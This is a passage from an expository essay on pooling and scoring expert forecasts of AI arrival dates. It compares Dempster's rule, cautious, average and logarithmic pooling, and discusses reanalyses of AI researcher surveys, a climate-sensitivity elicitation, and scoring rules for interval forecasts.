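If the analyst knows exactly what evidence two experts share, she can correct for it. Suppose both start with even odds on arrival by 2045. Both have read a published test result that triples those odds, and each has separate private evidence that doubles them again. Each expert then has odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. Multiplying their odds gives 36 to 1, or 0.97, but this counts the test result twice. Dividing by 3 gives the correct odds of 12 to 1, or 0.92. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies problems of this kind. AI forecasters seldom say how much each piece of evidence moved them, so the analyst usually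 has to guess what to divide by.

### How many independent experts a panel is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. The simplest case has n experts whose errors are equally large on average, with the same correlation r between every pair. They are worth

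n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts.

To see why, suppose each expert's error has a variance of 1, with a fraction r coming from a mistake they all share and the rest from each expert's own mistakes. Averaging n estimates shrinks only the part from the experts' own mistakes, so the average has an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The average of k independent experts would have an error variance of 1/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the formula.

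| Correlation | 2 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When the correlation r between experts is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them provide only as much information as two independent experts. In general the limit is 1/r, so adding a few people who reason differently helps more than surveying another thousand who reason alike.

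In the previous section, ten independent experts with a belief of 0.15 each had a combined belief of 0.80. If they are equivalent to only 1.82 independent experts, the combined belief is 1 − 0.85^1.82 = 0.26. This adjustment is rough because the formula applies to errors in numerical estimates, not to masses, but it shows how much the combined belief depends on the correlation. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also reports that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence.

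Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI timelines are correlated. Estimating the correlation would take many forecasts whose outcomes are known. The spread of the experts' answers doesn't reveal it, because a shared mistake moves every answer in the same direction. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, an analyst who judged the likely error of the average forecast from the spread alone would underestimate it by a factor of about ten.

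### Averaging the masses

The simplest rule that doesn't require independence is to average the experts' masses. For Experts 1 and 2, this puts 0.20 on {E}, 0.20 on {E, M}, 0.15 on {L}, 0.20 on {M, L} and 0.25 on the whole frame. The range for E is then 0.20 to 0.65, and each end is the average of the corresponding ends of the two experts' ranges.

Averaging amounts to picking one expert at random and believing that person. It therefore works well when experts contradict each other, and it doesn't produce conclusions that neither expert reached. Dempster's rule gave M a belief of 0.27, but averaging leaves that belief at 0.

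If the analyst copies the whole panel, the average stays the same, but copying only one side changes it. With five copies of Expert 1 and one of Expert 2, the range for E rises to 0.33–0.88. In *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinions in the Transferable Belief Model*, Ha-Duong (2008) objects that averaging favours views with many supporters, when a scientific theory should be judged on its merits. This is a good objection if the supporters learned the view from each other. If they reached it separately, their number is evidence, and averaging understates their combined support. For example, the combined belief of two independent experts who each have a belief of 0.4 in E should be 0.64, but their average is 0.4.

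### The cautious rule

Thierry Denœux designed the cautious rule for experts who share evidence. As Ha-Duong explains, the analyst first splits each expert's masses into pieces of evidence, each of which puts some of its weight on a single set and the rest on the frame.

Expert 1's forecast splits into two pieces. One puts 0.4 on {E} and leaves 0.6 on the frame. The other puts 2/3 on {E, M} and leaves 1/3. Combining them by Dempster's rule gives back the original masses:

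{E}: 0.4,

{E, M}: 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4,

frame: 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2.

Under the cautious rule, if several experts have a piece of evidence for the same set, the analyst keeps only the strongest. She then combines the remaining pieces by Dempster's rule. Copies of Expert 1 therefore add nothing. Expert 3, from the previous section, put 0.5 on E and 0.5 on the frame. Combining Experts 1 and 3 gives E a belief of 0.5 under the cautious rule and 0.7 under Dempster's rule alone.

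But for Experts 1 and 2, the cautious rule gives the same result as Dempster's rule, a range of 0.20 to 0.50 for E. Expert 1's pieces support {E} and {E, M}, while Expert 2's support {L} and {M, L}. None of these sets is the same, so the analyst keeps all four pieces.

The cautious rule's protection against double-counting shared evidence depends on how experts phrase their forecasts. Suppose two experts read the same article, and each takes it as 0.4 support for arrival by the end of a given year, but one chooses 2045 and the other 2046. The cautious rule treats these as different pieces of evidence and gives arrival by the end of 2046 a belief of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, while the minimum rule gives 0.4. The minimum rule is safer for timelines because experts can choose any year.

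The rule also requires every expert to leave some mass on the whole frame, because otherwise the masses can't be split. Ordinary probabilities put no mass there, so the analyst has to discount them slightly first.

### Logarithmic pooling

Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for experts who interpret the same evidence differently. With ordinary probabilities, the analyst raises each expert's probability for an outcome to a power, multiplies the results and rescales the products to sum to 1 across outcomes. The powers are the experts' weights and also sum to 1, so two equally trusted experts each get a power of 1/2. For a yes/no question, the pooled odds are the geometric mean of the experts' odds.

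Suppose one forecaster gives arrival by 2045 a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.5. Their odds are 1/4 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1/2, so the pooled probability is 0.33. The ordinary average is 0.35.

The two methods behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose both forecasters see a result and agree that it is four times as probable if the milestone arrives by 2045 as it is otherwise.

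| Method | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pooling | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Averaging | 0.68 | 0.65 |

If everyone agrees on how probable the new evidence is under each outcome, logarithmic pooling gives the same forecast whether the experts update before the analyst pools their forecasts or the analyst updates the pooled forecast. This property is called external Bayesianity.

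Lohn's brief describes external Bayesianity as the property that the order in which the analyst combines the experts doesn't matter. Order independence is a different property, and logarithmic pooling lacks it if she pools two forecasts at a time with equal weights. With forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, adding the 0.8 forecast last gives 0.59, while adding the 0.2 forecast last gives 0.41, because the last forecast gets half the total weight. Averaging has the same problem, and in both cases she can avoid it by pooling all the forecasts at once.

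Logarithmic pooling is very sensitive to extreme forecasts. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares two pairs of forecasts. The average of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers it only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the forecaster has good reasons for saying 0.1%, but not if she is overconfident. A forecaster who says 0% forces the pooled probability to 0.

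Lohn extends the method to masses by pooling them one set at a time. In his example, the experts' triplets (0.045, 0.255, 0.7) and (0.06, 0.24, 0.7) become (0.052, 0.248, 0.7). The combined belief in a catastrophe, 0.052, lies between the experts' beliefs of 0.045 and 0.06, whereas Dempster's rule gives 0.078, which is higher than both.

This works because both experts gave some mass to each of the three sets. It fails for Experts 1 and 2. Expert 1 puts 0.4 on {E} and Expert 2 puts nothing there, so the pooled mass on {E} is √(0.4 × 0) = 0. The pooled masses on {L}, {E, M} and {M, L} are also 0. Only the frame has mass from both experts. Its pooled mass is √(0.2 × 0.3) = 0.24, which rescaling raises to 1. The pooled forecast is total ignorance, even though both experts were at least 0.7 sure of arrival by 2100.

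The analyst can avoid this by pooling the pieces of evidence that the cautious rule uses. She weakens each piece by taking the square root of the weight it leaves on the frame, then combines all the pieces by Dempster's rule. For example, Expert 1's evidence for {E} leaves √0.6 ≈ 0.77 on the frame instead of 0.6. Pooling two identical experts then returns their shared forecast, and pooling Experts 1 and 2 gives E a range of 0.15 to 0.65. This version also keeps external Bayesianity if the new evidence is a mass function that the analyst combines by Dempster's rule.

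### When only one expert may be right

The minimum rule treats both experts as reliable. If the analyst thinks that at least one of them is right but doesn't know which, she can take the larger of the two possibilities for each period. For Experts 1 and 2, the maximum is 1 for E, 0.7 for M, 1 for L and 0.3 for X.

E now has a range of 0 to 1, because Expert 1 may be right that it will happen and Expert 2 may be right that it won't. The maximum rule still preserves some agreement, since X has a possibility of 0.3 and arrival by 2100 therefore has a necessity of 0.7, the lower of the experts' two values.

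The equivalent rule for masses, which fitted the modified version of Zadeh's example, assigns each product of the two experts' masses to the union of the corresponding sets. It gives arrival by 2100 a belief of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, because it allows for the two experts' evidence failing independently.

Adding an expert can never narrow the range in either version. A single expert who knows nothing makes the whole result uninformative, so the analyst has to choose the experts carefully.

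The table compares the rules for Experts 1 and 2. Its last column shows the belief in E when the analyst mistakes two copies of Expert 1 for two experts. That belief should be 0.40.

| Rule | By end of 2030 | By end of 2045 | By end of 2100 | Two copies of Expert 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.20–0.50 | 0.67–0.90 | 0.90–1 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 0.20–0.50 | 0.67–0.90 | 0.90–1 | 0.40 |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0–0.50 | 0.67–1 | 0.67–1 | 0.40 |
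| Average | 0.20–0.65 | 0.40–0.85 | 0.75–1 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic, by set | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic, by piece of evidence | 0.15–0.65 | 0.47–0.91 | 0.71–1 | 0.40 |
| Maximum | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0.70–1 | 0.40 |

All the rules except Dempster's pass the copying test, so the test can't determine which of them to use. The average seems the best choice for two experts who disagree this much and may share evidence, because it keeps what they agree on and leaves the rest mostly open.

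### How the analysis moved the dates in an AI survey

The choice of pooling rule has already affected published AI timelines. Adamczewski's reanalysis of AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how far an analyst's choices can move a forecast date, although the survey answers predate most of the progress that current forecasters take into account.

Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative probability curve. The original analysts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's points and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points.

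Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the responses. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three points, and to his surprise the combined forecast hardly changed.

The choice between mean and median mattered much more. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0, 0, 0.05, 0.9 and 1 that a milestone will be reached by some year. The mean is 0.39 and the median is 0.05. For the automation of all occupations, most respondents gave very low probabilities for 2040 and 2060, while a few gave high ones, so the mean was far above the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed one cluster near 0 and another near 1. In the later years the median overtook the mean, so the median curve rises later but more steeply than the mean curve.

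Adamczewski preferred the median, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He chose it because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the median probability for each year or the median year for each probability. He couldn't use the geometric mean of the odds, because for nearly every year some of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1.

He also merged the questions about tasks and occupations, because in principle they should have the same answer. The next table shows the years by which the combined forecasts reach each probability.

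| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original, all occupations | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His summary gives 2110 for the occupations median, but his text gives the published 2116.)

Adamczewski's 20% date for the merged question is a year later than the original 50% date for tasks. His range from 20% to 80% is also narrower than either original range, although merging two questions with such different answers can't have made anyone more certain. The narrowing comes from using the median, and a reader could easily mistake it for agreement among the respondents. But the middle half of their curves ran from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. Discussing the analysis in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, Grilo (2025) agreed with a reader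 that a 100% chance by 2103 was too high.

The question's format also affected the forecasts. Among respondents asked to name a year when all tasks would be automated, the median forecast was a 50% chance within 20 years. Among those asked to give a probability for fixed years, the median was 30% within 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years.

The gap between tasks and occupations also appeared in the 2016 survey. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, report that its median was 45 years when the question was about tasks and 120 when it was about occupations. In 2018 they surveyed people at two large AI conferences and one devoted to human-level AI. The conference a person attended had a statistically significant effect on every forecast, and the human-level AI group gave earlier dates with less uncertainty. An analyst who pooled all the responses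 would therefore have got an earlier date by recruiting more people at that conference.

The original survey plots included a 95% confidence interval for the mean curve, which shows how much the mean might change with a different sample of similar researchers. As Adamczewski points out, this interval doesn't measure how widely the respondents disagree, and an interval containing 95% of their curves would cover almost the entire plot.

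He recommends reporting at least two points on the curve instead of one median year, along with the range of responses. Reporting the results of other reasonable analyses would also help, because a reader who sees only 2047 or only 2073 can't tell how much the date depends on the analyst's choices.

### Sixteen climate scientists

Analysts in other fields have faced the same problems. In 1995, Sandra Sandri, Didier Dubois and H. W. Kalfsbeek proposed a possibility-based method for pooling expert judgments about quantities such as equipment failure rates. The analyst first tests the experts on quantities whose values she knows, scoring both accuracy and precision, and then chooses a pooling rule that suits their reliability. Analysts can't run such a test for distant AI milestones.

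Ha-Duong studied a case with the same limitation. In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists, who gave probabilities for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming from a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The usual range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The scientists shared data and models, yet one was certain the value was below 1.5°C, while others gave substantial probabilities to values above 4.5°C.

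Ha-Duong divided the possible values into seven ranges. He then converted each scientist's probabilities into masses on nested sets, using the more cautious of the two conversions described earlier.

His method assumes that scientists facing an unsolved problem tend to form schools of thought, each with its own theory. He sorted the 16 into four groups by the shape of their answers. Three allowed for cooling as well as very high values, four allowed for high values but not cooling, eight ruled out the extremes, and one was certain of a low value. Within each group he used the cautious rule, because members share evidence. Between groups he assumed that at least one school was right, so he multiplied the schools' masses and assigned each product to the union of the corresponding sets.

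| Rule | Below 1.5°C | 1.5–4.5°C | Above 4.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.07–0.69 | 0.27–0.93 | 0–0.45 |
| Dempster, each expert 80% reliable | 0.02–0.03 | 0.97–0.98 | 0 |
| At least one of the 16 is right | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–1 |
| Four schools | 0–1 | 0–1 | 0–0.61 |

Dempster's rule made the scientists look almost unanimous, even after Ha-Duong had discounted each one by 20%. He considered this precision largely unwarranted because the rule had counted their shared evidence many times. Assuming only that one of the 16 was right gave a useless result, with 0.99 of the mass on the whole frame. Using the schools gave a somewhat better result, which left 0.18 of the mass on the whole frame and limited the plausibility of values above 4.5°C to 0.61, although the bounds for the other two ranges remained 0 and 1.

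The only one of the 16 experts who was certain of a value below 1.5°C had a large influence on this result, because as a separate school this person counted as much as the group of eight. Since this school almost completely ruled out a value between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the combined result could not include any belief in that range. Ha-Duong intended to protect minority views in this way, but it also means that one mistaken expert can remove most of what the others know from the result.

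The result also depended heavily on the grouping. When he merged the two groups that allowed high values, the plausibility of a value above 4.5°C fell from 0.61 to 0.15. When he used averaging instead of the cautious rule within each group, the plausibility rose to 0.95. The method failed when he kept the scientists' exact probabilities instead of converting them to nested sets. Members of the same group then contradicted each other so much that three of the groups were nearly eliminated, and the belief in a value below 1.5°C, the lone scientist's view, was 0.79.

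The conversion to nested sets is a guess about what the scientists knew. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* provides some independent support for making that guess cautious. It used a choice experiment to show that studies of this kind may understate how uncertain experts are.

Ha-Duong noted that research available in 2008 made a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C look unlikely, although his results gave it high plausibility. The research still allowed for values above 4.5°C, as his results did. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range and 2 to 5°C as the very likely one. The answer from Dempster's rule was close to this later consensus. This doesn't vindicate the rule, because double counting exaggerates whatever most experts believe, and here the majority seems to have been right. A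 single quantity also can't show which method would do better over many questions.

### Schools of AI forecasters

Grouping experts into schools before combining their forecasts would suit AI timelines, because many forecasts rest on a few arguments. One school might extrapolate METR's measurements of the tasks that AI can complete. Another might reason from how long past research projects and technologies took, as Davidson did, and a third might doubt that present methods can reach the milestone. Halstead and Lifland would belong to the same school because they share a model.

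The analyst should group experts by their reasons rather than their forecast dates. Ha-Duong grouped experts by their answers only as an illustration, and recommended studying who publishes with whom, analysing interviews and asking the experts how their field divides. Two AI forecasters could both say 2035 for unrelated reasons, which would make their agreement informative. Two others could give dates decades apart because they interpret the same benchmark differently. A survey could identify the evidence behind each forecast by asking respondents which evidence would change their forecast most if it turned out to be wrong.

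Within a school, the minimum rule seems better than the cautious rule because it doesn't depend on experts choosing the same years. If the experts in a school strongly contradict each other, the analyst should average their forecasts or split the school.

Combining the schools is harder. Ha-Duong's assumption that at least one is right makes sense for rival theories of a physical constant, but several schools of AI forecasters could be partly right, or all of them could be wrong. Under that assumption, a single school certain that AI will never reach the milestone would also reduce every positive lower value to zero, as the lone climate scientist did. The average of the schools is more informative, and unlike an average over individuals, it doesn't depend on how many members of each school answered the survey.

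Morgan and Keith doubted that analysts should combine experts' judgments in many such cases, and preferred to show decision-makers the separate judgments. This is good advice for AI timelines, but decision-makers will often want a single summary as well. For Experts 1 and 2, an analyst could publish the average range of 0.20 to 0.65 for arrival by 2030 next to the original ranges of 0.4 to 1 and 0 to 0.3. The average alone would look like moderate uncertainty, even though the experts' ranges don't overlap.

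## Whether interval forecasts can be scored and calibrated

An analyst who must choose between experts, or discount one of them, wants to know how accurate each has been. Forecasting tournaments measure accuracy by scoring single probabilities. Scoring a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 1, is much harder, and several theorems seem to rule it out.

### Why honesty pays for single probabilities

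The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2030 a probability of 0.4. If she reports q, she expects a penalty of

0.4 × (1 − q)² + 0.6 × q² = 0.24 + (q − 0.4)².

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.4, and her penalty is the squared difference between the probability she reports, q, and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). She expects a penalty of 0.24 if she reports 0.4, 0.25 if she reports 0.5, and 0.40 if she reports 0. Every dishonest report has a higher expected penalty than the honest one. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if the honest probability is always the only best report. Some reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. If the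 penalty were the absolute difference instead of its square, she would expect a penalty of 0.4 + 0.2q and should report 0.

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) applies the Brier score to a medical expert system and notes that a disease without clear-cut signs produces many probabilities near 0.5 and therefore a poor score. Forecasters' scores are therefore comparable only when they answer the same questions. The doctors' assessments there were imprecise, and the analysts turned each one into a single number before scoring it. This is the easiest way to score a range, but it ignores the range's width.

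### Lindley's argument

In 1982, the statistician Dennis Lindley used scores to argue that probability is the only sensible way to express uncertainty. He imagined someone who describes uncertainty with numbers of any kind, and an assessor who gives each number a penalty once the truth is known and adds up the penalties. For a wide class of scores, unless the numbers are probabilities or can be converted into probabilities by a fixed formula, some other set of numbers would have had a lower total penalty whatever happened.

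Expert 2's lower values, 0 for E and 0.7 for "not E", show how this works. Their total Brier penalty is 1.49 if E happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The probabilities 0.15 and 0.85 would have received lower penalties in both cases, 1.445 and 0.045. This is much like a Dutch book, with penalties instead of money.

I. R. Goodman, Hung Nguyen and Gerald Rogers replied in 1991 that Lindley's conclusion depends on his assumptions, including how the assessor totals the penalties. They recast the argument as a game and found that some measures that break the rules of probability, including some belief functions, can be admissible in a more general version of the game.

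Adding up penalties is the natural choice, so this reply may not persuade many Bayesians. A simpler reply is that Lindley's assessor misreads the forecast. Expert 2 gave 0 as the lower end of a range that runs up to 0.3, not as an estimate for E. Lindley's argument is sound for people who use one number per event, but to assess ranges, the assessor needs a score that takes both ends into account.

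### Why no ordinary score works for ranges

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that a score for interval forecasts cannot be strictly proper if it is a single real number. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves a version of this result that is easy to follow with an example.

Suppose the assessor keeps the Brier score for single probabilities and wants to extend it to ranges, such as the forecaster's range of 0.3 to 0.6 for arrival by the end of 2045. The extended score must assign her range one penalty if the milestone arrives by then and another if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is the average of the two, weighted by the probability of arrival, so it changes linearly with that probability.

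Forecasters with exact probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 who report them honestly expect penalties of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.24. The line showing the expected penalty for reporting the range can't be below these values, because those forecasters must not be able to do better by reporting the range. It can't be above them either, because the forecaster with the range must not be able to do better by reporting a single number, whichever probability in her range is right. No straight line meets both conditions, since one that runs from 0.21 at 0.3 to 0.24 at 0.6 has a value of 0.23 at 0.5, where it needs to be 0.25.

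The same problem arises with any strictly proper score, because an honest forecaster's expected penalty is always a curved function of the probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that the only score that meets both requirements is the same for every forecast, which makes it useless.

The proof assumes that the score is one real number, that it depends only on the forecast and the outcome, and that an honest report must be at least as good as any alternative under every distribution in the forecaster's set. The third assumption is the most demanding. A forecaster with a wide range of probabilities often can't say which of two reports is better, for the same reason that she can't name one probability.

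### Ways around the theorem

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane avoided their own result by scoring each forecast with several numbers instead of a single real number. Their rule compares forecasts on the first number and uses the others only to break ties. It is strictly proper for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, such as judging each report by its worst expected score.

In *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues ask instead which single probabilities a forecaster would be willing to submit to an ordinary strictly proper score. If she accepts every report that is best under at least one distribution in her set, her list of acceptable reports is exactly her set of probabilities. But if she chooses the report with the best worst-case score, she gives only one number. Under the Brier score, that number is 0.5 if her range contains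 it, and otherwise the endpoint nearest 0.5. Expert 1, with a range of 0.4 to 1 for E, would report 0.5, as would someone who knew nothing. Expert 2 would report 0.3. The list itself isn't scored, so a forecaster isn't penalised for misreporting it, and the method recovers her range only if she is honest.

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, score a range of probabilities by the decisions it leads to. They assume that the data come from a set of distributions, like tosses of coins with varying biases. A user picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss under the forecast, and the score is the loss that follows. Forecasting the true set then never does worse than forecasting anything else, but for every loss function there is some set for which a single distribution scores equally well. Ranges are more useful when the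 forecaster doesn't know what the user will do with them, since every rival forecast does worse than the true set under at least one loss function. For AI timelines, it is still difficult to say what the true set would be for an event that happens once.

Singh and colleagues bring in the decision-maker too, but use randomness to make the score strictly proper. The decision-maker announces that, after the forecaster reports, she will mix the distributions in the forecaster's set using randomly drawn weights, act on the mixture, and give the forecaster a share of the result. For a range of 0.3 to 0.6, a weight of one half gives 0.45, and other weights give other values. If the forecaster reported 0.45 instead of the range, her report would match the mixture from her honest range only when the weight was one half. With the Brier score as the loss and all weights equally likely, this would raise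 her loss by an average of 0.0075.

However, the guarantee depends on the odd assumption that the forecaster evaluates each draw as if the correct probability were her own range mixed with the same weights. If she knows nothing and honestly reports 0 to 1, this assumption leads her to expect an average penalty of 1/6. Her actual average penalty is 1/3 whether or not the event happens, while a report of 0.5 would have received a penalty of 1/4 either way. A forecaster who noticed this would hide her ignorance by reporting 0.5. The method is strictly proper by its own definition, but it seems a poor way to reward people for admitting what they don't know.

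Konek (2023), in *Evaluating imprecise forecasts*, accepts a trade-off instead. He treats a forecast as a set of judgments about which bets are worth taking, and averages two kinds of error: endorsing bets that turn out badly and failing to endorse bets that turn out well. Reporting a wider range leads to fewer errors of the first kind and more of the second. This is a sensible way to describe the trade-off, but someone has to choose how much each error counts, and that choice determines how wide a range scores best.

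### Calibration and the empty forecast

Calibration is a less demanding test than a score. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines a set of forecasts as calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. A forecaster who gives each of 100 events a probability of 0.6 is calibrated if 60 of them happen. Höltgen proves that if forecasts are calibrated on every group of outcomes with equal stakes, the forecaster's total expected utility equals the total utility she gets.

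A set of interval forecasts passes a weaker calibration test if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower bounds and the sum of the upper bounds. Ten forecasts of 0.3 to 0.6 pass if between three and six of the events happen. Ten forecasts of 0 to 1 pass whatever happens, so calibration can't be the only test.

Betting has the same loophole. *Randomness is inherently imprecise* (2021) describes a game in which a sceptic can take any bet that a range commits the forecaster to. If Expert 2 gives E a range of 0 to 0.3, the sceptic can buy tickets on E at 0.3, and her stake more than triples if E happens. If her money grows many times larger over a long series of forecasts, the ranges were probably wrong. But a forecaster who gives a range of 0 to 1 offers her no bet that she could profit from. Schervish and colleagues add that this range is also the safe choice for a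 forecaster who suspects that her opponent is better informed.

One remedy is to fix the interval's width in advance. The forecasters in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) can say 0.3 plus or minus a small margin, but can't widen the margin to protect themselves. This works for a long series of similar forecasts, such as daily rain. For AI timelines, it would defeat the purpose of using intervals, which is to let forecasters give wider ones on questions they know less about.

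Bayesians who report a distribution over probabilities face a version of this problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) calls such forecasts epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same distribution, the event happens as often as the distribution's average implies. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it checks confident and unconfident forecasts separately, even if they have the same average. But it compares the frequency only with the average. If a confident group and an unconfident group both average 50%, and half the events in each happen, both pass, whether or not the forecaster had good reason to be less sure about one of them.

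No test based on outcomes alone shows that a range had the right width. An assessor can still report both calibration and average width and, if two forecasters are equally well calibrated, prefer the one with narrower ranges.

### What rounding does to accuracy

If people can't forecast precisely, rounding their forecasts shouldn't worsen their scores. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. They rounded the forecasts into a few bins, including bins that match phrases such as "likely" and "very likely", and compared the scores before and after.

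Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy, which makes sense because their forecasts contained more information, but precision also helped people without rare talents. The result didn't depend on extreme probabilities, a particular scoring rule or questions that were about to close.

The losses from rounding are small in absolute terms. If forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly, replacing each with the midpoint of its bin raises the average Brier score by (1/7)²/12 = 0.0017 with seven equal bins and by 0.0093 with three. Detecting differences this small takes a very large number of forecasts.

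The study is good evidence that numerical judgments about politics are not always spurious, but it gives less support to exact probabilities for AI in 2060. Most of the tournament's questions closed within about a year, and even the longest horizons were short compared with the L period. Participants also received regular feedback, and many questions had useful precedents. Earlier research by Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project, found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years out.

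Rounding is also different from reporting a range, because a forecaster who rounds 0.37 to 0.4 still claims a single probability. Friedman and colleagues showed that rounding discarded information the forecasters had. The study didn't test whether people who report both ends of a range, perhaps with a best guess inside it, forecast worse than people who report one number.

### Forecasts of events without precedent

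Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than most defenders of ranges, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Much of their argument would also apply to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past events, but nothing is similar enough to extinction from AI. She can derive the probability from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for technological progress and governance. Otherwise, she can offer her own judgment and rely on her track record, but they argue that skill at predicting elections doesn't carry over to events so unlike elections.

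Errors about rare events are also hard to detect. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%. With the logarithmic score, which scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score better. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

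This last problem matters much less for timelines. Many forecasters give arrival by 2045 a probability well away from 0 and 1, where errors are easier to detect. The lack of close precedents still applies, as Davidson's wide range of reference classes showed, and so does the wait for results. Tournament organisers have tried to avoid the wait by rewarding people for predicting each other's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor note that this worked for some questions about Covid-19 policies, but they worry that forecasters would anchor on published medians. When AI forecasters share evidence, there is a further risk that one of them can score well by making the same mistakes as the others.

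The best reply is that governments still have to make decisions. A government that doesn't prepare for early arrival is treating early arrival as unlikely, and it has no track record for that judgment either. Explicit numbers at least let other people see the judgment and criticise it. Other people can also partly check a forecaster's skill, because someone who expects the milestone by 2030 should expect certain kinds of progress in 2027.

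This reply justifies asking for forecasts, but not trusting exact ones. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments imposing burdens on people based on numbers that nobody can explain, not to forecasting as research or as help for private decisions. Ranges don't remove that objection, since the ends of a range need reasons too, but a range of 0.1 to 0.7 is much harder to mistake for a measurement than a probability of 0.4.

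### False confidence

Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson made a different case against single distributions in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2019). Satellite operators use noisy tracking data to calculate the probability that two satellites will collide. Balch and colleagues noticed that worse data can lower this probability.

Suppose two satellites collide if their centres pass within 20 metres of each other. An analyst starts by treating all their possible relative positions as equally likely, then updates on a measurement with a normally distributed error. The collision probability is highest when the measured distance is zero, where it equals 1 − exp(−20²/(2σ²)), with σ the standard deviation of the error in each direction.

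| Tracking error σ | Highest collision probability that any measurement could give |
|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.86 |
| 50 metres | 0.077 |
| 200 metres | 0.005 |
| 1,000 metres | 0.0002 |

With an error of 200 metres, the analyst will always be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites will miss, even if they are about to collide. The data are too poor to show whether they will collide, but the analyst must still spread a total probability of 1 over the possible positions, and nearly all of those are misses.

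The false confidence theorem generalises this. Whatever method an analyst uses to turn data into a probability distribution, there will be some false claims to which she is likely to give a high probability. Martin and colleagues blame additivity, the rule that probabilities of separate outcomes add up, and recommend possibility measures instead.

In their method, the possibility of a position is the probability of getting a measurement at least as far from it as the actual measurement. The possibility of a collision is the highest possibility among the positions that would cause one. If the error is 200 metres and the measured distance is 300, the nearest position that would cause a collision is 280 metres from the measurement. The possibility of a collision is exp(−280²/(2 × 200²)) = 0.38, while the Bayesian probability is about 0.002. If the satellites are on a collision course, the possibility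 of a collision will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. The method also avoids sure losses, as *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) explains.

A Bayesian can answer that most satellites do miss each other. If the starting distribution is right, only about 0.2% of the passes with this measurement end in a collision, and an operator who moved a satellite every time would waste a lot of fuel. This argument depends on the starting distribution, whereas the possibility measure gives a guarantee for every true position but produces many false alarms.

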